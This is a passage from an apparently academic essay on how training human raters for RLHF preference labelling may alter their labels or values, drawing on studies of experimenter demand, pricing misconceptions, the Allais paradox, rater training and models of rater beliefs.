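The evidence on repeated questions within a survey is fairly reassuring. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) studied experiments that question people before and after a treatment, and concluded that the repetition hardly distorts the treatment's estimated effect. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. Wood and colleagues likewise found that asking more questions did not produce a larger effect, although most of the studies asked only one question about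 people's intentions. Neither result comes from asking people to make anything like fifty near-identical comparisons.

### Telling people what the researcher expects

Training influences raters more directly than questioning does, because the designer tells them which path is better. The closest parallel in research is experimenter demand, in which participants work out what a researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. It is hard to measure because participants don't usually say that they are trying to help the researcher.

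De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured how much people change their behavior to match what they think researchers expect. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, who did one of eleven standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. In the investment task, some participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected them to invest less. If these messages are stronger than any hint in an ordinary experiment, the average investment without such pressure must lie between the averages of the two groups.

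In their model, a participant chooses an action $a$, such as an amount to invest, to maximise

$$U(a) = v(a) + \phi\, a\, E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is what the action is worth by the participant's own standards. $E[h]$ is the participant's belief about what the experimenter wants, from −1 for a low action to 1 for a high one, and $\phi$ is how much the participant cares about pleasing her. The experimenter is trying to observe the action that maximises $v(a)$ alone. She observes it if participants have no idea what she wants or don't care.

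The formula also describes a trained rater if $a$ measures how strongly her labels favour one kind of clip. Training pushes $E[h]$ close to 1 or −1, because the designer has said which clip is better. How far the labels still reflect the rater's own standards then depends on $\phi$.

On average, the groups that received opposite expectations ended up 0.13 standard deviations apart. The gap was close to zero for a tedious typing task without performance pay, and 0.29 for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. De Quidt and colleagues also tried a stronger message, "You will do us a favor if you" invest more, or less, than normal. That widened the average gap to 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. If the opposite messages had equally strong effects, each one moved people by about half the average gap, or 0.07 for a stated expectation and 0.3 for a request.

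Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis. In one experiment, people are less willing to support attacking a country if the survey describes it as a democracy. If respondents wanted to help, telling them this hypothesis should have widened that difference. Telling them the hypothesis made no detectable difference in any of the five experiments.

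The researchers then offered a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the effect of describing the country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare, the effect grew by 5 points, a borderline significant increase. Respondents from a commercial survey panel did not change their answers even for the bonus.

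### Why the two results differ

The two groups of researchers measured different things. Suppose people give a stranger $4 out of $10 when they are anonymous and $5 when the stranger knows their name. Told that the researchers expect generosity, people in both conditions then give 50 cents more. De Quidt and colleagues would record a 50-cent rise in giving. Mummolo and Peterson would record no effect, because the difference between the two conditions is still $1.

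Their respondents also had a harder task. They had to work out which answer would support a claim such as that people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party, whereas someone who reads "invest more" only has to do so. Many respondents also missed the message. Without any information, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list, and in the first two surveys stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the suspicion that this inattention fully explains the reassuring result.

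Later work mostly supports the view that experimenter demand seldom ruins an experiment. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined a dishonest researcher who presses one group to do more and the other to do less. Even that did not remove or reverse any of the four effects they studied, whether participants came from a laboratory or from either of two online platforms. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the likely impact to be limited.

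This is less reassuring for designers of RLHF systems than for experimenters. An experimenter compares two groups, so an influence that affects both equally cancels out. A learner has no comparison group, so if training makes every rater favour coins, the full effect is included in the learner's estimate of what a coin is worth.

Training also removes much of what protects surveys. Raters don't have to guess a hypothesis, because they have instructions on how to choose. They can't easily miss those instructions, because the program corrects their practice answers. People who label for a living also have a reason to comply, since whoever wrote the instructions may decide whether they get more work.

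### When people know they are training an AI

Even without instructions, raters may have their own ideas about what an AI system should learn. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept even a very unequal split.

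*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, describes research in which participants received offers from other people or from an AI system. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI. They report that these participants rejected more of the unfair offers, which cost them money. The participants did so even when they would never meet the AI they were training.

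*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments and found the shift again. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and used payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train anything. People who had trained the AI in the first session continued to reject more unfair offers, which the researchers interpreted as a new habit.

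Whether the first shift would spoil a dataset depends on what the developer wants to know. A participant who turns down an offer of $1 out of $6 to teach an AI fairness is expressing a real value about how the AI should treat people. That answer may be useful to a developer who wants a fair AI, but it would mislead one who wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life.

The persistence is more relevant to rater training, because it shows that people can keep answering a certain way after the reason for it is gone. It doesn't show that participants had come to care more about fairness, since they could have been repeating what they did last time. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three more experiments with the game to investigate whether people change their behaviour intuitively, following social norms, or deliberately, for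 personal gain. Personal gain probably doesn't explain all of the change, given the earlier finding that people gave up money to train an AI they would never meet.

These studies have the same three authors and use the same game, in which fairness is unusually prominent. Few people feel as strongly about how a van should collect coins as they do about fairness, so raters in a delivery game may be less inclined to try to teach the AI. Raters who judge replies about politics or self-harm may be more inclined to do so.

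### How far a short training session could move a rater

Research on demand effects suggests that a training session of about an hour is much more likely to change raters' answers than their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' partial return training raised fit by 22 percentage points, or about 0.44 standard deviations for a yes-or-no outcome. This is more than the roughly 0.3 standard deviations from a direct request, and several times the effect of a stated expectation. The comparison is rough because labels vary differently from amounts of money, but the effect is about the size one would expect from people following clear instructions. If raters are complying, substitution is likely when the designer supplies the points, and loss is likely when she only tells them to ignore what happens after the clip.

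Value change is harder to rule out, but it is probably smaller. If training affected people no more than an ordinary questionnaire does, the averages in the two reviews would suggest an effect between zero and a quarter of a standard deviation, fading over weeks. The preregistered trials support the low end. Those figures describe behaviour, and the change in people's values could be smaller still. But rater training is more intensive than a questionnaire, and neither review gives a figure for such training. The habit that people formed while training an AI is a reason not to assume that rater training has no lasting effect.

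Studies of reactivity rarely examine selection, but one provides an example of it. De Quidt and colleagues accepted Mechanical Turk workers only if they had completed more than 500 tasks and had an approval rating above 95%. Researchers commonly set such limits to get careful participants, but the limits also favour people who are good at giving requesters what they want. A developer who recruits raters this way will have filtered for compliance before training begins.

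The figures for trained raters cover only the labels they gave straight after training. To detect value change, researchers would also need to observe the same people when nobody was asking them for labels. For example, researchers could let trainees drive the van themselves, with no score on the screen, and see whether the trainees had started making detours for coins. Asking trainees whether their values had changed would be less reliable, because people readily defend a reply they never chose.

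No one brought the trainees back later, either. If they still followed the rule a month later when asked neutrally which path they preferred, that would suggest a habit or a changed value. If they went back to their old answers, the training would probably have changed only what they reported.

The training experiment offers a rough version of the method de Quidt and colleagues used, because the partial return trainees and the regret trainees labelled the same 500 pairs after opposite instructions. On the pairs where the two models disagree, the gap between the groups would show how far training can move their answers apart. It could not show where untrained raters' own values lie between the two groups, because the control group's answers may contain mistakes and guesses about what the researchers wanted.

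## When does training people how to answer remove error?

The untrained raters in the delivery game probably misjudged some clips by their own standards. If a designer could train them out of those mistakes, she would have better evidence of what they want. Economists train the people in their experiments for this reason, and employers train managers before they rate staff. Some of this training clearly removes error, but some teaches people to give the trainer's answer, and it can be hard to tell from the results which has happened.

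### A card worth two dollars

A misunderstanding about how a task works can look just like an unusual preference. Cason and Plott (2014) demonstrated this in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*. They gave each of 244 people a card worth $2 to anyone who kept it, and asked for the lowest price at which the person would sell it. A random draw then set a price. People who had asked for that price or less sold the card at the drawn price, and everyone else kept the card and collected $2. Economists often use this procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, to find out what things are worth to people.

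The best answer is $2. Suppose someone asks for $3 instead. If the drawn price is above $3 or below $2, she ends up with the same money as if she had asked for $2. If it is $2.50, she keeps a card worth $2 and misses the chance to sell it for 50 cents more. If she asks for $1, she may have to sell the card for $1.50. No other answer ever does better than $2, whatever she thinks about risk.

On the first try, only about one person in six asked for a price within a few cents of $2. Cason and Plott's explanation is that many of the others thought they would receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale. Under that belief it makes sense to ask for more. If the drawn price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $M$ dollars, someone who asks for $b$ and expects to receive $b$ will calculate her average payment as

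$$b\left(1-\frac{b}{M}\right) + 2\cdot\frac{b}{M}$$

which is highest at $b = (M+2)/2$. When the highest possible price is $6, she should ask for $4, and when it is $8, she should ask for $5.

Someone who asks for $4, and someone whose price rises from $4 to $5 when the range of possible prices widens, may both know that the card is worth $2 and have misunderstood how they will be paid. An economist who didn't know the card's worth could easily conclude that the first person had become attached to it and that the second had no settled value for it. Cason and Plott conclude that economists should not interpret choices as preferences without qualification.

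Their account of the confusion may be too simple. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* sets out a more direct check, comparing how people behave in this task and in the one they supposedly mistake it for. If people confuse the two, they should answer alike in both. But asking for $4 is a mistake whatever the cause, since it can only lose the seller money.

Explaining the payment rule to these sellers would be a full correction. The explanation doesn't mention what the card is worth, so if the card were worth $3, the same explanation would lead people to ask for $3. After the training, their answers would depend more closely on the card's value, as the causal test of validity requires.

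The best argument for training raters to follow partial return is that they may be making a similar mistake. A rater who picks the clip that ends nearer the goal doesn't know that a learner assuming partial return will infer that she dislikes coins. Telling her how the learner interprets labels is like telling the sellers that they will receive the drawn price. It gives her a reason of her own to answer differently if she wants the system to learn what she cares about.

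### Mugs and lotteries

The card had a known value, but most things don't. People usually ask for more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The popular explanation, the endowment effect, is that owning something makes people value it more. *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) investigated whether misconceptions about the procedure could explain the difference instead. Someone used to haggling, for example, may open with a high price when selling and a low one when buying.

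Plott and Zeiler trained people in how the pricing procedure worked and let them practise with lotteries for real money before asking them to price a mug. After this training, buyers and sellers no longer differed in how they priced the mugs. In a later reply to critics, Plott and Zeiler say that researchers can make the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for such goods appear or disappear by choosing whether their procedures control for misconceptions.

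Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the original study had also produced data on lotteries, which the 2005 paper did not report. In those data, sellers still asked for significantly more than buyers offered, and the difference persisted. Isoni and colleagues repeated the procedures and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. If the training had corrected a general misunderstanding of buying and selling, it should have removed the gap for both.

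Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery gaps were associated with unstable attitudes to uncertainty, and that they had warned readers about the limits of their procedures. That may be right, but it implies that people who have learned how to answer can still lack a settled answer to give. The mug result is also less secure than it looked, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) report a failed replication in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*.

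Even a perfectly reliable result for mugs would be harder to interpret than one for cards. The experimenters could check answers about the card against $2, but nobody knows what a mug is worth to the person holding it. If owning a mug makes people like it more, training that leads owners and buyers to name the same price would remove a true difference between them. The gap would also disappear if the training corrected a mistake, so its disappearance alone can't show whether the training helped.

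### Learning the procedure and learning the value

Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer (2005) distinguish institutional learning, which is finding out how a procedure works, from value learning, which is finding out what one wants. Learning which price a seller will receive is institutional, while tasting a wine before bidding for it is value learning. The sellers of the $2 card needed only institutional learning. People who price a mug may need both kinds, and pricing a lottery probably takes more value learning, because few people have thought about what a 30% chance of $8 is worth to them.

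The distinction also helps in judging the discovered preference hypothesis, the claim that experience brings out people's true preferences. In 1996, James Cox and David Grether reported that the reversals between choosing bets and pricing them faded when people traded bets repeatedly in a market with feedback. This seemed to support the hypothesis. Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer (2009) then found that some kinds of market experience removed the familiar reversals but created new inconsistencies. If experience had only taught people the procedure and revealed values they already had, the type of market should have made little difference to their eventual choices and prices.

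An instruction can also teach people both how to answer and what to answer. "You will receive the drawn price" explains only the procedure. "Think about how often you would use the mug" prompts people to consider what they want without giving them the answer. "A mug like this is worth about $6" gives them the answer. Rater training can contain all three kinds of sentence, and nothing on the screen will show raters which is which.

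### Showing people that they broke a rule

A mispriced card costs its owner money, but many supposed errors only break a rule of rational choice. The best-known example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais gave his colleagues in the early 1950s.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
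| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. In each choice, however, there is an 89% chance that both options give the same result, which is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In both choices, A gives 100 million in the remaining 11% of cases, while B gives 500 million in 10% and nothing in 1%. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore outcomes that the options share, so anyone who picks A in the first choice should also pick A in the second.

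Leonard Savage, the statistician who had made this principle part of his theory of choice, broke it when Allais gave him the problem. He thought it over, changed his answer and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais believed Savage's first answer was not an error, because a careful person can reasonably give special weight to certainty. Savage's change of mind doesn't settle who was right, since he had more reason than most people to side with his own theory.

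Mongin (2019), a study of the Allais paradox, interprets Allais as holding that a rational person tries to bring particular choices under general rules that he is prepared to answer for. This suggests an experiment in which people make choices, see which rules those choices follow or break, and then decide which rules to accept and whether to keep their choices. Someone who accepts a rule but keeps a choice that breaks it is irrational by his own standard. If he instead rejects the rule after thinking about it, an economist's approval of the rule is not enough to show that he has made a mistake.

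Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had tried something similar in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against their answers, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The choices were imaginary and the group was small, but the result was much the same when 147 people did a similar test for real money. Of the 60 who first broke the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading an argument in its favour. Of the 87 who first obeyed it, 31 switched to the pattern Allais defended after reading his side, and 2 broke it in the opposite way. The number breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61.

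The experiment would have been very misleading if everyone who broke the principle had read Savage's argument and nobody had read Allais's. Violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, and it would have been natural to say that people had recognised their mistake. A designer who explains only the merits of her chosen preference model is running this one-sided version of the experiment. However, a wish to please the experimenter does not fully explain why people switched, because such switching should have been about equally common in both groups, and Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers while Allais's persuaded 36%.

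In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a result closer to Savage's. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first saw six standard rules of rational choice in abstract form, with coloured circles in place of lotteries. One rule was that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants could let it make a choice for them or make that choice themselves, which gave them a financial reason to select only rules they agreed with. They then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Whenever a participant had broken a rule she had selected, the screen showed the rule next to her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

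People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study wanted the rules and selected each one about 85% of the time, but they broke the rules they selected as often as people who hadn't selected them. When they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck think the people who changed their choices were correcting mistakes, but they caution against generalising.

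*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that this design and the one that confronts people with arguments both involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck anticipated this worry and included the opposite of each rule as a control. One opposite was that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Only about 11% of people, on average, wanted such rules, but those who selected one could also break it and then see the conflict. The table counts only conflicts between a person's choices and a rule she had selected. Independence is the rule most closely related to the sure-thing principle.

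| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six opposite rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

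The 20% in the second row is a rough estimate of compliance. People have little good reason to change their choices to fit a rule that nobody should want, so these participants were probably confused or following the rule because it was on the screen. The same tendency could explain some of the 47%. People who selected an absurd rule may be unusual, but Nielsen and Rehbeck also found a gap among participants who had selected both a standard rule and its opposite. These participants changed their choices to fit the standard rule 40% of the time and to fit the opposite 19% of the time. This suggests that, at least in the laboratory, some people revise their choices because they endorse the rule and not merely to comply with it.

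The difference disappeared online, where most labelling studies recruit their raters. People revised their choices to follow independence 31% of the time, and to follow its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive participants giving noisier answers. If researchers had tested only independence online, they would have found the same 31% and could have counted every revision as a corrected mistake.

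Online participants who scored below average on a test of whether they stop to question an answer that comes easily were more likely to change their lottery choices to fit the independence rule (36%) than to drop the rule (17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for people who dropped the rule. The less reflective people may have revised quickly because they strongly preferred the rule, or because they were deferring to it. A third possibility comes from one participant, who found the choices that conflicted with the rule the most troubling and switched them all to whatever the rule recommended. A rule is a convenient way to decide for someone who doesn't know what she wants, but following it doesn't reveal a preference she had beforehand.

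### Managers and true scores

Industrial psychologists have trained raters for much longer than AI developers have. For decades they worried especially about two errors, leniency and halo. Leniency is giving everyone high scores. Halo is letting a good general impression raise the scores for every separate quality, so that a likeable lecturer also gets top marks for punctuality. A popular kind of training described both errors to raters and taught them to spread out their scores to avoid them.

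John Bernardin and Earl Pence (1980) found that training raters to avoid leniency and halo reduced both, but also made their ratings less accurate. They concluded that raters had replaced one habit with another. Suppose a lecturer deserves 6 out of 7 for clarity, 6 for preparation and 5 for fairness. An untrained rater who likes her gives 7, 7 and 6, each one point too high. A trained rater, who has learned to distrust high scores that are close together, gives 6, 4 and 3. The trained rater's scores show less leniency and halo, but they are off by four points in total, compared with three for the untrained rater's. Good lecturers are often good at several things, and the training taught raters to treat an accurate report of that as an error.

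Nobody would have noticed the damage without a separate measure of accuracy. Judging rater training by how well answers fit the preference model risks missing similar damage, as partial return training showed in the delivery game.

Psychologists then moved to frame-of-reference training. The trainer explains each quality to be rated and gives examples of behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score. Raters practise on recorded performances, and the trainer tells them which scores they should have given and why. In a 1994 review, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that this training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average, a large effect. In a later review, Sylvia Roch and colleagues (2012) estimated the gain at 0.50, still larger than most of the effects of questions and hints on behaviour.

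Accuracy here means closeness to "true scores", which are usually the average ratings of experts who have studied the recordings carefully. The trainer teaches raters the same standard that the experts apply, so after training the raters agree more with the experts, and the researchers record this as greater accuracy. The finding is sound in this limited sense, because people can learn to apply someone else's standard to performances they haven't seen before.

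For an employer, that is usually enough. A hotel can decide what it means by good service, and a manager who rewards staff for something else has misunderstood the job. The hotel doesn't need to know what the manager personally admires in a receptionist. In RLHF, frame-of-reference training likewise suits a developer who wants people to apply a written policy, but not one who wants to learn what people value. If the second developer has experts decide how much a delay matters and trains raters until they agree, the rise in accuracy measures how completely the raters have adopted the experts' view.

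Much rating work mixes questions that have a right answer with questions of opinion. A rater who compares two pieces of code has to judge whether each one runs, which an expert may know better than she does. She may also have to judge whether clearer code is worth a small loss of speed. Training against expert answers removes error from the first judgment, but on the second it can only replace her opinion with the experts'. Since both judgments go into a single label, a higher accuracy score won't show how much error was removed and how much opinion was replaced.

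### Whose mistake is it?

The $2 card remains the clearest case of correction because the seller was wrong by her own standards. She wanted money and was giving some away. A trainer could show her this without knowing what the card was worth. Training raters for regret can correct similar mistakes. Suppose a rater wants the van to arrive as soon as possible and approves of a turn because she hasn't noticed a shorter road. Showing her the road corrects her mistake about the map and makes her label a better guide to what she wants.

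But whether a route is the best one also depends on the rater's values. For the invented collector, who enjoys coins and doesn't mind how long the trip takes, a detour for two coins is a good decision. A trainer who marks it wrong is teaching her how much a move should count against a route, rather than teaching her about the map. The trainer has then become the expert who sets the true scores. This difference doesn't show up in the delivery game because everyone had been told how much a move counts against a route.

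Outside such a game, feedback on practice answers is a problem for either rule. Designers can correct a rater who adds up her own valuations wrongly only if they already know those valuations, which are what they are trying to find out. They could instead let raters practise on invented points, where the right answer is known, and stop correcting them once they judge by their own values. Plott and Zeiler did roughly this when they trained people on lotteries and then asked them to value a mug. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' spaceship follow-up did part of this, but its raters never judged by their own values.

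Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could also reject a rule after seeing what it implied, but the raters in the delivery game could not. The partial return trainees only partly accepted their rule, yet they followed it at least as closely as the regret trainees followed the rule they had accepted. By the standard Mongin finds in Allais, labels that follow a rule the rater wouldn't endorse are poor evidence of her values, even if they are consistent. The regret labels are better evidence by this standard, but people who agree with a rule they learned ten minutes ago may be only temporarily persuaded, as the readers of Savage's and Allais's arguments were.

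The comparison with the card is still the strongest defence of partial return, but it requires the trainer to tell raters the truth about the procedure. She would say something like "the program will assume that you counted only what happens inside the clip, so please do that, using your own sense of what each thing is worth". A rater who hears this learns how the program will use her answer and what it will leave out. The sellers did not have to worry about omissions, because a single price can express everything a card is worth to its owner. If the clips stop too early to show what the rater cares about, she may reasonably reply that the clips or the program should change. The trainees in the delivery game learned instead that the better path is the one with the higher score so far. That is a claim about good driving, and a rater could doubt it without having misunderstood anything.

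## Could the learner's model be changed instead?

A rater who objects that partial return ignores where the vehicle is heading may be right. The designer could then change the learner instead of training the rater. The designer could give the learner a better rule, model what raters believe, learn people's errors from data, or correct their answers afterwards. All of these require less of raters than training does, but the designer has to know something about people that she can't learn from their labels.

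### A rule that describes people better

The best-developed repair replaces partial return with regret. To compare the two, Knox and colleagues taught the delivery game to people recruited online, with the points expressed as dollars, and collected 1,812 labels from 50 of them. They measured how much probability each model assigned to labels it had not been fitted to. The typical probability, converted from the published losses, was about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Regret described the labels better, but neither model came close to predicting what a given person would choose.

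Regret leads partly because people also considered what could happen after the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters still tended to pick the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more.

Regret, the better description, also produced better driving when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. That tie makes partial return look better than it was, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to help the learner that assumed it. Without that batch, that learner did worse than random driving.

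The regret model still assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which the researchers had deliberately made hard in this game. Some later models replace perfect play with what the rater expects to happen. Others change what counts as a reward. Kim and colleagues (2023), for example, used a weighted sum of rewards in which the reward for a step can depend on what happened before it.

### What raters believe about the agent

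Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to swerve will prefer the inland road. A learner that assumes her preferences are based on regret could wrongly infer that she values longer drives.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed a model that allows for such expectations. It keeps the form of the regret model but replaces perfect play with $\pi_b$, the behaviour the rater expects from this agent:

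$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi_b}(s_t)\big]$$

To test whether beliefs affect labels, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the third.

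The result also depends on heavy filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only the highest-confidence answers from 46 people per group. The crash may also have made people nervous about driving in general, but when participants wrote about the car's skills straight after the video, those who had seen the crash described the car as less safe.

Dandekar and colleagues also asked which beliefs raters *ought* to hold. Their answer is accurate expectations of the best this agent could do after training on the comparisons at hand. Only with unlimited, error-free labels and an agent capable of perfect play does that mean expecting perfection. In a simplified setting, they proved that a mistaken belief of size $\delta$ about one action costs the trained agent at most

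$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a point on the next move counts compared with a point now. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point costs at most 10.

The simulations varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated raters expected it to. With a random-move rate of 0.5, the agent scored −7.36 when raters expected that rate and −8.45 when they expected no random moves. Accurate expectations gave the best result at three of the four rates. The exception was a rate of 0.1, where the agent scored 1.47 when raters expected that rate and 3.11 when they expected no random moves.

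This ideal suits a designer who wants a good agent more than one who wants to know what people value. A rater who picks the inland road because this car steers badly has mostly told the designer about the car. If a later car steers well, her label is out of date even though she still wants the same things. The learner could correct for this only if it had information about what she believed at the time.

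The paper's practical advice is still to change the raters, by showing them clips of the agent's current behavior before they label. Dandekar and colleagues call this truthful calibration if the clips are representative, and manipulation if someone has picked them to steer the labels. Truthful calibration gives raters facts about the agent and leaves the value judgments to them, much as explaining the payment rule did for the sellers of the $2 card.

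### Separating goals from beliefs

Another approach allows for raters being wrong about what will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a rater adds up the rewards inside a clip and then adds her own estimate, accurate or not, of the rewards that will follow. They call the total the bootstrapped return. The learner fits the rewards and the estimates together.

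Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who believes that a robot that leaves by the left edge will reappear on the right may approve of a move to the left. If the left edge is a dead end, a learner that models it as one and assumes regret will infer that she sees something valuable there. The bootstrapped learner can attribute her choice to a mistaken estimate instead.

The same method helps with the coin example, in which clip A collects two coins and ends 6 moves from the goal, while clip B collects none and ends 2 moves away. When 88% of labels favour B, B leads by 2 points. With a coin worth $c$ and the rater's estimates written as $V_A$ and $V_B$, the learner knows only that

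$$2c + V_A - V_B = -2$$

The learner no longer has to infer that a coin is worth −1, but it can't yet determine the coin's value. Comparing two clips of equal length that end on the same square would determine the value, because the estimates cancel and only the coins differ. If those labels give $c = 1$, then $V_A - V_B$ must be −4, the penalty for A's four extra moves.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which learners, given unlimited labels, would recover rewards that match the rater's goals. In the middle row, the learner knows how the environment really works.

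| Rule the raters follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The model in the last column tolerates the widest range of rater behavior, partly because partial return is a special case of bootstrapped return in which the rater always estimates that what follows is worth zero.

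This flexibility requires more labels. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a grid of 25 squares, only one of which was worth reaching. One rater understood the grid and the other believed in the reappearing robot. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range. At 50 labels each, that would take 300 people. Comparing clips that end on the same square reduces the number needed, but the researchers left such pairs out to make the test harder.

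They also rescaled the learned rewards before checking them, so adding the same amount to every step didn't count as an error. That makes sense for their robot, which never stops. In the delivery game, however, that error could leave the vehicle driving forever, so a designer would also need clips of different lengths.

### Learning how people err

If no handwritten rule is quite right, the learner might work out the rule from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid instead of labelling clips. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. A neural network had to learn how each turned rewards into actions, and then infer the rewards.

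Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's rewards and how they plan, so the researchers added assumptions. Every version of the method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also used tasks where the person's rewards were already known, and another started from the assumption that people are close to rational. The table shows how well an agent acting on the inferred rewards did by the person's true rewards, averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person.

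| What the learner assumed or learned | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned the biases, with known rewards on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Assumed rationality with random slips | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learned the biases with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour very well, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For a perfectly rational person on new grids, it predicted 72% of actions, against 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. A flexible model of people can therefore give the same false reassurance as trained raters, because it too can match people's behaviour without correctly inferring what they want.

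Learning the biases had another drawback, since the network could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality, the share for an overconfident person rose to 97.5%, from 82% and 87% with the two learned versions. But with the same planner, the share was only 8.7% for a person who was rational apart from random slips. Better networks would probably narrow the gap, but they wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption.

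An earlier approach is to specify the possible biases by hand and infer from the data which ones are present. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation, and its algorithm's inferences largely matched those of human judges who saw the same behaviour. Observing only a few actions often left several sets of preferences possible.

A known bias can even help a learner infer what someone values. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behavior doesn't reveal which she prefers. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger one. Training raters to be more rational could therefore remove information that a learner with the right model of their bias would have used.

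Real raters also improve with practice, so one fixed model may not suit both their early and late labels. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone still learning a task. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

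### Correcting answers afterwards

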